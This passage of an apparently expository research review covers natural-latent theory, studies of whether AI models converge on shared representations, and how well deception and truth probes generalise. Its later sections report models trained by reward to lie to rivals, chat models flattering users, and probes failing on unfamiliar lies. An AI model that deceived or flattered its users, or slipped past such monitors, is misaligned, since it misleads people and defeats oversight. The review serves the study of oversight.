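The counterexample post also considers the case where the environment has one true distribution and both agents look for latents that are natural over it. This assumes the disagreement away, and the agents can't observe the true distribution directly. Wentworth has since mentioned another way around the problem, based on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024). The 2024 post describes how two idealised predictors could agree on what counts as "one of those" when one of them orders an unfamiliar drink. He says this version is robust to approximate agreement. However, a Solomonoff inductor considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight, which no real learner can do.

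### Concepts that survive a change in proportions

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024) presents a result motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of the marker and also over the parts of the car, but that alone doesn't show that the two latents are the same.

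Suppose the data are a mixture of several component distributions P₁, P₂ and so on, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1:

P[X] = Σ αⱼ Pⱼ[X].

A latent here is a fixed rule that assigns every observation either a value or a probability for each value. If the rule gives an approximately natural latent for every choice of weights on the components, it also gives one in each component, because one allowed choice puts all the weight on that component.

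Wentworth considers this version trivial and also offers one that assumes less. The second version requires the latent to be natural only at the current weights, provided that small changes to the weights leave the error unchanged. That condition is unnecessary for redundancy. The mixture's redundancy error, ε, is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, and no error can be negative, so a component with weight αⱼ has an error of at most ε/αⱼ.

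Mediation is harder, and the weaker assumption doesn't seem to be enough for it. Suppose the two observables are colour and shape, and dataset A is mixed half and half with its opposite, in which red things are always square and green things always round. Colour and shape are independent in the mixture, so an empty latent mediates between them perfectly. Its error is zero, the lowest possible, so small changes in the weights hardly affect it. But within each component, colour determines shape, so the empty latent has an error of one bit. The safe version of the theorem is therefore the one that varies the weights over their whole range.

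That version handles the million-bit channel rather well. Alice's latent and Bob's both fail its condition. If a working and a broken channel are equally likely, the empty latent leaves about 500,000 bits unexplained, and someone who sees only the output is missing about 500,000 bits of the input on average. One latent that passes equals the copied string when the strings match and is blank when they don't. Someone who sees only one of the strings knows what this latent would be if the channel worked, but not whether it did, so the error is at most one bit. Alice and Bob could both use this latent and mean the same thing by it, though they would still expect it to take different values.

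The redundancy bound is weak for rare components because it divides the error in the mixture by the component's weight. Alice's latent has an error of 2⁻³⁰ bits, and the broken channel has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ in her beliefs, so the theorem allows an error of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, when the channel is broken. Her actual error is about that large. If the broken channel had a weight of 10%, the bound would be only ten times the error in the mixture. The mathematical case for varied data is that a summary that works across a mixture is guaranteed to work in each part only if each part has a substantial share, or if the shares vary enough during training to reveal failures.

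A reader of the theorem illustrated it with a trading firm that averages the forecasts of several models of the stock market. The firm notices that a latent called "market factors" explains why share prices move together, and that half the shares are enough to estimate it. If both conditions hold however the firm weights its models, every model must include market factors. If one model merely produces random prices, the latent will fail when that model gets most of the weight. Wentworth agreed with this interpretation. The theorem does not guarantee that a latent meeting these conditions exists, or that training will find one.

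### Red and round with 1% exceptions

The example of red and round things shows how easily approximately natural latents can differ. Suppose 98% of a learner's data come from dataset A, where colour and shape always go together, and 2% from dataset B, where they are independent. Half the objects in B are red squares or green round things, so these exceptions make up 1% of all the data. As before, the learner sees two patches of each object.

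Colour alone is approximately a natural latent over the two patches. Either patch reveals it, so redundancy is exact. Mediation fails slightly, because someone who knows only the colour can still learn the shape from one patch and use it to predict the other. The error is the average uncertainty about shape given colour:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

Shape alone has the same error as colour alone, for the same reason. Colour and shape together have no error. All three therefore count as natural latents if we allow an error of up to a tenth of a bit.

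This is consistent with the theorems. If one latent mediates to within 0.081 bits and another is exactly redundant, the first should determine the second to within 0.081 bits. Colour does determine shape that well, because the two agree on 99 objects in 100. But the guarantee applies only to this mixture, and the error of colour alone grows with the share of data from dataset B.

| Share of data from dataset B | Exceptions | Mediation error of colour alone (bits) |
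|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.286 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.811 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

In the last row, colour carries no information about shape, so a learner that used colour to decide what counts as round would be wrong half the time. The pair of colour and shape has zero error in every row. Apart from relabelled versions, it is the only latent that does, because two exact natural latents over the same observables must determine each other. Requiring a latent to be natural at every mixture of A and B therefore selects the finer concept. Two learners that both met this requirement would share the concepts of colour and shape even if one had seen 1% exceptions and the other 25%, although their predictions would differ too much for the translation theorem to apply.

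The 2% from dataset B makes this possible. Someone who has only dataset A can't produce red squares by changing proportions, and all the rules that fit dataset A stay exactly natural. Even with the exceptions, the learner has little reason to represent shape separately. Because the exceptions are rare, leaving shape out loses an average of 0.081 bits per object, and a learner with limited capacity might use that capacity better elsewhere.

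Whoever runs the test also has to know which proportions to vary. The components are obvious with coloured shapes. To test a concept of deception this way, developers would need to list the kinds of situation in which deception might look different, and the test would not cover any they failed to think of.

### Summaries that involve chance

Most of the progress since 2025 concerns the easier case, in which everyone agrees on the distribution. One result clarifies which latents the theorems cover by settling whether every approximate stochastic natural latent (the looser kind, which may contain its own randomness) has a deterministic counterpart. Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in April 2025. They published their own proof that August but later withdrew it. It failed because of a false step that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found.

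About a year after the first attempt, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The proof took about a month of work with language models and has been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The theorem applies to any distribution over two finite observables. If some stochastic latent has mediation and redundancy errors that add up to ε, a deterministic latent exists whose errors add up to at most C × ε, where C is the same constant for all such distributions. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covers that version.

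The first value of C was 1,771. For a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, this guaranteed a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.77 bits, which is too loose to be useful for a concept that holds only one bit. Other people soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, which reduced the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. The smallest possible value is at least 1.948, and numerical tests suggest it's around 2. The result also extends to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

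A simpler version of the theorem turned out to be false. It would have guaranteed a deterministic latent that explains at least as much as the stochastic one and is only somewhat harder to recover. But a stochastic latent can reveal an observable at random, only some of the time, which explains a little while adding only a small recovery error. If the observable has just two values, a deterministic latent must reveal it completely or not at all. So the theorem has to allow some tradeoff between errors in explanation and errors in recovery.

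The new proof still covers only one distribution at a time. It makes the deterministic theorems apply more widely but does not resolve Alice and Bob's disagreement over the channel.

### The price of noise

Two posts from the summer of 2026 work out how natural a latent can be when the observations are noisy. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* begins with a random bit and a copy of it, over which the bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits, but nothing except a constant can be determined with certainty from each one alone. The post calls this essentially the problem of tiny mixtures, since a very small change to the distribution destroys the exact latent but leaves nearly all of the correlation.

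Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026), has Alice and Bob watching one room through different cameras. For any concept Λ of what is in the room, part of Λ may be impossible to recover from Alice's camera alone, and part may be impossible to recover from Bob's. These two remainders add up to

I(Λ; X₁,X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ),

where I is the information that two things share. The first two terms together are whatever the concept contains beyond the information the cameras have in common. The last term is the mediation error. A concept that explains everything the cameras share usually has to contain more than they share, and the excess can't be recovered from one camera.

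The post calculates the smallest possible errors when both observations follow bell curves with correlation ρ. If the concept explains all of the correlation, the remainder on each side is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. With a correlation of 0.9, the two observations share about 1.2 bits and the remainder is at least 0.46 bits. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and falls to zero only when the observations become identical. If the concept can leave part of the correlation unexplained, the larger of the two kinds of error can be reduced to about a fifth of a bit when the correlation is high, but no further.

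The same half-bit appears in a die of unknown bias. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, the bias explains everything the runs have in common. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. The half-bits for the two learners add up to one bit, so even Lorell's theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, far more than two runs of any realistic length would share.

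Half a bit is small for a quantity that people want to know to many decimal places, but it matters more for a yes-or-no judgement. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* gives an example in which one observer's signal is a copy of another's with 10% of the answers flipped. The signals share 0.53 bits, and the simplest complete explanation of what they share contains 0.87 bits. The difference of 0.34 bits is the total that one or other observer can't recover alone, which is a large part of a 0.87-bit concept.

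*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept and our version will each contain a remainder relative to the other. It calculates these remainders for two observers who have different views but the same beliefs about how those views are related. A person and a model trained on different data may also disagree about how their views are related, and the post doesn't calculate how much that disagreement adds. It also leaves aside distributions that nearly split into separate cases, such as the tiny mixtures, which its methods provably can't handle.

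## Whether larger and more varied data bring models to the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents apply only to learners that already make the same predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models become more alike as they grow and see more data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that networks with different designs, purposes and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, so a model that learns enough from either should come to represent the event.

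Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions rather than needlessly complicated ones.

They also give a proof for an idealised world, in which images and words each record every event without losing anything. A learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. It does best if the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

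log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. Images and words record the same events, so they give the same probabilities and therefore the same similarities.

The formula's values also depend on the training distribution. In dataset A, half of all objects are both red and round, so the value for "red" and "round" is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. In dataset B it is log₂(0.25/0.25), which is zero. Two learners could therefore record what they see perfectly and still learn different similarities because they saw different samples of the world. The proof assumes that both learners see the same events, so it can't separate the effect of a shared world from that of a shared dataset. Huh and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the proof, since real observations lose information and no photograph, for example, conveys a belief in free speech.

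### Comparing neighbours and comparing whole geometries

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same items and checking which ones each network represents as similar. They can't compare the activations number by number because the two networks have different units.

One way to compare two networks is to check whether items have the same neighbours in both. For each item, researchers list the k items with the closest activations in each network, then calculate the share that the two lists have in common. If k is 10 and the lists share three items, that item scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned images, giving the image to one and the caption to the other.

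Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole geometries. It starts by subtracting each network's average activation. It then makes a table of the similarity between every pair of items, with entries Kᵢⱼ for one network and Lᵢⱼ for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is 1 if the tables are proportional. Every pair of items counts, but the largest differences between items dominate.

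Huh and colleagues mostly compared models by checking how many of an item's nearest neighbours they shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more visual tasks were more alike. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, better language models also matched vision models more closely, even when each model had trained only on text or only on images. But the highest score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A score of 0.16 means that the models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. The researchers leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

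This test doesn't distinguish convergence caused by the world from convergence caused by human data, because people chose the pictures and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues suggest that some of the convergence may occur because researchers tend to build systems that resemble people.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two networks each have d units, and each unit gives every one of n items a random number drawn independently from a bell curve. The networks' CKA should be zero, but its expected value is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is about 0.16 for 200 units and 0.89 for 8,192. The effect is smaller in real networks because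 their activations vary mainly in a few directions. The problem is also much smaller for neighbour overlap, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 24-layer networks allow 576, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

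Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the best-matching pair of layers as before, and repeat this many times. They then find a threshold, τ, that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

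(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. Shuffling doesn't change the width or depth of the networks, so wide and deep ones have to pass a higher threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They note that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report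 only whether there is evidence of convergence beyond chance.

### Which items are linked, and at what distance

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, all the items are connected with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

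After calibration, this score also rose with model ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues then made both measures stricter by giving less weight to shared links whose lengths differed more between the two networks.

| Strictness (τ in You and colleagues' formula) | Weight of a link whose length differs by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
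|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but the scores also rose less with model ability, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The local part of that conclusion is better supported than the global part. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. It isn't very surprising, then, that the global measure closely follows the local one.

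### What happens with more items

In a set of 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it, so the comparison is only loosely "local". If the set has only a few pictures of cars, any two models that recognise cars will give a car the same neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. With that many candidates, a vision model's nearest match for a car could be another car in the same pose, while a language model's could be a caption about the same make of car.

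As the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and their agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These lower scores are still far above chance, but many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers' filters had missed. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection did not by itself make agreement impossible. When the lists grew with the collection to always contain the nearest 1%, agreement between vision and language models held steady.

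Stronger language models matched the vision model better on the original small set, but not noticeably better with a million items and ten neighbours. Even on the small set, recent language models did not continue this trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting the next word.

Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100–250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances between items, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision models. The figure was 83–92% with CKA, because CKA gives most weight to broad differences. The models seem to separate items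 into the same categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

The shared-data view predicts this pattern, since agreement is closest between models that learned from the same kind of data. But the physical view is also consistent with it, because images and captions record different things, and the theory of natural latents doesn't guarantee the same latents for different observables. Under either view, these results give little support to the idea that models converge on fine distinctions regardless of their training data.

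### Models of molecules and materials

Models of matter are a better test of whether convergence needs human descriptions, because many learn from the positions of atoms and from energies calculated with approximations to quantum mechanics. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, including models of molecules, materials and proteins and a few ordinary language models. Some received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, while others received molecules written as strings of characters.

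Models that read strings and models that used positions resembled each other more than vision and language models had in earlier work. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium.

Nobody described these materials in everyday language, so the similarity can't come only from how people write or what they photograph. This supports the physical view but doesn't rule out shared data as an explanation. UMA and many of the other models had trained on OMat24, the collection that the test materials came from. Training on OMat24 would tend to make a model both better at predicting those energies and more like UMA. People also chose which materials to simulate and which approximations to use.

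There is direct evidence that the choice of dataset affects how similar models are. On materials like those in their training data, models with different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same design trained on different datasets. Strong models resembled one another, while weak models made different errors.

The pattern reversed on large, complex molecules unlike most of the training data. Nearly all the models did poorly there, yet their representations contained almost the same information and grouped by model design instead of by dataset. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse, in which the models encode whatever their design preserves and miss the features that matter. Two models can therefore have similar representations because both captured the relevant structure or because both missed it. Telling these cases apart requires checking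 the models' predictions as well as their similarity score.

### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Language models can also have similar representations of problems they fail to solve. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested 16 language models on 800 problems. Among the 14 smaller models, average similarity (CKA) was 0.897 on problems that few of them solved and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly, while other kinds of problem allow many routes to the right answer.

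Similarity also depended on the stage of processing. The paper divides each network at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. If this is right, a researcher who understands how one model reads a question may learn little about how another model answers it.

The general warning is better supported than the details. With about 200 problems in each group and layers thousands of units wide, CKA can be high by chance, and the paper doesn't use Gröger and colleagues' calibration. Neighbour overlap, which width affects much less, also showed greater similarity on hard problems. The 0.274 is harder to interpret, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives deep layers a CKA of 0.917. Late layers also prepare words from each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even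 if the reasoning in earlier layers were the same.

Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Some of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found an effect of design. Three language models of one type were more like each other than like a fourth of a different type when measured by CKA, but not when measured by neighbour overlap. Neither paper can separate the effect of the world from that of human data, since all of the models learned from text that came largely from people.

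*Convergence Without Understanding* warns against safety arguments that treat agreement between models as a sign of truth, because models may share the same failures. If a developer uses five models to check a sixth and all five miss the same problems, they give less protection than five independent checkers would.

### An experiment that would separate the world from the data

Several experiments vary the possible causes one or two at a time. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with different amounts of overlap in their data and tasks. More overlap in either usually made the networks more alike, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. For one test, they made pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. They could then change the task without changing the pictures, by training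 one network to name the shape and the other to name the digit.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) instead kept the world fixed as a set of city coordinates and used seven geometric tasks to generate training data from it. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. Models trained on several tasks arranged them more similarly, even when they shared no tasks. This is good evidence for Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks, and it suggests that variety in the data matters as well as quantity. But all the tasks used the same small set of coordinates, so no model's training data could have left out a part of the world that the other models' data covered.

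The closest experiment with real images is by Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of one vision model on ten million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. They measured how well each model's activations predicted the brain activity of people looking at photographs. All three became more brain-like during training, so some of the resemblance doesn't require everyday pictures. The model trained on ordinary photographs resembled the brain most, even in the first visual area of the cortex, but testing with ordinary photographs gave it an advantage. Satellite and cell images also differ from photographs both in what they show and in who chose them and why.

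A cleaner experiment would vary the world and the method of collecting data separately. Researchers could simulate two worlds with the same kinds of objects but different regularities, such as which materials conduct heat or which shapes tend to be heavy. In each world, one collector would use cameras and written descriptions to record what people find interesting. Another would use different instruments to sample places and times at random. The datasets would be the same size and share no recordings. Researchers would train networks of several designs on each dataset, then use calibrated scores to compare the networks on new objects recorded in both ways.

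| | Same collector | Different collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Same world | Similar on either view | Similar if the world fixes the concepts |
| Different worlds | Similar if the way of collecting data fixes the concepts | Different on either view |

Comparisons are informative when only the world or only the collector changes. The physical view would gain support if networks in the same world became more alike as both collectors gathered more data. If the networks remained different, more data of the same kinds would not be enough to bring them to the same concepts. The researchers could also vary how often each kind of object appears, since the mixture theorem suggests that concepts are more robust if they remain useful across many proportions.

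The experiment's designers would need to measure more than the geometry of the networks' representations. They could also test whether each network can learn a concept from a few labelled objects and then sort the rest, including rare combinations that neither collector had recorded often. The experiment would still be a simulation built by people, but its designers would know exactly what each network's training data included and left out.

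Another proposal is that models converge on language. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure that gives different scores in the two directions. Vision models matched the neighbourhoods of language models slightly better (0.577) than language models matched those of vision models (0.566). The researchers interpret this as vision models moving towards language. But their own simulations show that a difference in how tightly the items cluster can produce such an asymmetry on its own, so the result needn't show any such movement. If language is the endpoint, convergence would reflect human data more than the physical world.

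### Why average similarity says little about rare cases

Oversight often concerns cases that are rare in ordinary data, and average similarity can be nearly perfect when two learners disagree about all of them. Take the earlier mixture in which 1% of objects are exceptions to the rule that red things are round and green things are square. One learner represents colour and shape equally strongly, while another represents only colour. If ρ is the correlation between colour and shape, the CKA between these learners is

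√((1 + ρ²) / 2).

When 1% of the objects are exceptions, ρ is 0.98 and the CKA is 0.99. The learner that represents only colour can't tell a red square from a red circle, and if it uses colour to decide what is round, it will be wrong about every exception. If "red and round" stood for ordinary honest conversations and the exceptions were the deceptive ones, a CKA of 0.99 would not be reassuring, because the learner could still misjudge every deceptive conversation.

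If the test used dataset B, where colour and shape are independent, the CKA would fall to 0.71, which at least shows a difference. But CKA can't distinguish a missing concept from a weakly represented one, because a learner that represents both concepts, with shape at a tenth of the strength of colour, would also score 0.71. That learner has the information a monitor needs, and a probe might find it.

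Comparing neighbours has a similar weakness because it averages over items. If two models share all their neighbours for 999 items in a thousand and none for the other, the average is still 0.999. Calibration can't fix this, since it shows only that the average is higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues' larger collections help by testing finer distinctions, but even 15 million ordinary images may include few of the cases that matter.

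Two networks with identical geometries may still have different concepts, because a concept's boundary can fall in a different place in each. The four rules that fit dataset A also illustrate what philosophers call the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying which of several things a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together can't resolve this problem, and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

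For oversight, it would be more useful if researchers reported agreement separately for cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and also compared models with people. Two language models may agree closely about a borderline deception because they were trained on similar text, or because neither represents the feature that makes it deceptive, just as the models of matter fail to represent relevant features of unfamiliar molecules.

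## Whether tools for reading human concepts in models work beyond the data they were built on

An overseer can't judge from agreement between models whether a particular detector will work. To watch for deception, someone has to build a detector from examples and then rely on it in cases unlike those examples. If it fails in those cases, the model may lack the concept, or the examples may have been too narrow.

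Researchers can partly distinguish between these explanations by training a new detector on the unchanged model's activations with better examples. If the new detector works, the information was there and the old detector missed it. If it also fails, the cause is still unclear, because the right examples may still be missing or the information may be in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so it is picking up something closely related to lying but with the sign reversed.

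### Several kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for one kind of truth also detects others. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical conduct. They also assembled examples of two unusual kinds of lie. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B, the main model they studied, answered a science question and then changed its answer to match one suggested by a user who claimed expertise. For the second, they paired existing true and false statements with a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expected a false statement, and a true one counted as the lie.

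Every probe scored above 0.95 on examples like those it was trained on. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but it failed almost completely on both kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest examples scored even lower on ordinary true and false statements, at about 0.28. This is probably because true statements were labelled as lies in its training data, so a probe that had partly learned to detect literal truth would rank ordinary truths as lies.

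When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. The model therefore had information that the narrow probes had missed. This is reassuring only about the kinds of lie in the joint training set. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may still get past a broadly trained detector.

They also found that the model has no single "truth" direction. They fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes. Each of the first five directions classified every domain well, though all five were at right angles to one another. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain can pick up any mixture of general and domain-specific directions, and the examples from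 that domain don't determine which mixture it gets.

Comparing two probes' directions can show in advance how well one will do on the other's data. If a and b are the directions and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, the useful comparison is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, against 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the probes' directions. Unlike the cosine, the correlation is barely affected by the thousands of directions along which the activations hardly vary. But calculating it requires a probe already fitted to the new domain, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

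Chat training changes how these directions relate. In the base versions of two Llama models, trained only to predict text, probes trained on ordinary truths detected the flattering lies with a score of 0.74. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, although the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. The chat models still represent the difference between a flattering lie and an honest answer, since the joint probe detects it, but a probe that worked on an earlier version of a model may stop working on a later one.

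### When two labels always agree

Researchers have sometimes found that a truth probe scores below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, reported an average score of 0.376 on unfamiliar domains across four models after reinforcement learning. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the probe's training data can also produce below-chance scores, so such a score is not enough to show that the model has learned to hide what it knows.

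In Jayabahu's experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Someone who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. A model that plays the game well tells allies the truth and tells rivals the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone fits a truth probe using only conversations with allies, a natural choice because honest examples are easy to collect. In those examples, the secret bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so using either one as the label produces the same probe. Nothing in the data makes it a truth probe rather than a probe for the answer the game calls for, just as nothing in dataset A separates red from round. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

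Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to rivals on every test trial. In conversations with rivals, the true answer and the answer the game called for are opposites, so a probe's scores for detecting each must add up to 1. At the final layer, a probe fitted on allies alone scored 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement, but the true bit was clearly still in the model.

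Under aliasing, whether a probe fails depends on chance or on details of the fitting. Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and fitted two probes only on conversations with allies, one under a reference wording and the other under a second wording. Both classified new ally conversations under the second wording perfectly, but on rival conversations under that wording, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. More testing on ally conversations would not have shown which probe would work on rivals.

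The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a harder version, in which the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to work out the bit. A stated bit was readable by layer 4. In one Gemma model, the inferred bit was unreadable through layer 16 but perfectly readable in later layers, which suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. Mixing allies and rivals had removed one ambiguity, but the probes still did not transfer reliably from stated bits to inferred ones. On another Gemma model, probes fitted to the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when applied unchanged to the inferred one.

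Jayabahu did not rerun the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, so aliasing is only a possible explanation for its result. The remedy, fitting a probe on rival conversations, also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving people, and the people who most need a detector may not have caught the model deceiving anyone.

### Detecting the request for a lie

Deception datasets often have a milder form of this problem, because the easiest way to make a model give false answers is to instruct it to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, once with a prompt asking for honest answers and once with a prompt asking for false ones. Probes distinguished the two sets almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998.

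But the models didn't always follow the prompt, and between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may have been correct. The probes flagged these about as reliably as the false ones, so they were detecting the prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the prompt produced. An overseer might still want to know about such an intention, but a probe like this doesn't show whether a particular answer is false.

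The original probes also did much worse when Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including Shakespearean, childlike and sarcastic. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four.

| Average score on the four unseen styles | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
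| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Most of the larger model's recovery from 0.485 seems to have come from reading a better layer, though varied styles helped at both sizes. The second experiment read a different layer of the larger model, and its probe already scored 0.921 with no styles added (middle row). This casts doubt on Kumar's conclusion that the larger model's collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

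Adding styles addresses only one kind of narrowness. In the largest model, a plain probe built from the factual questions scored 0.147 on a dataset of answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. Kumar takes failures like this as evidence that no single direction represents deception. Another piece of evidence is that the direction along which activations vary most detects deception rather poorly, with scores from 0.61 to 0.80. That result can't rule out a single direction, because each of the nearly perfect probes is itself a single direction. The probes' failures to transfer are better evidence, but Ying and colleagues saw similar failures and then found a joint probe that worked everywhere they tested it.

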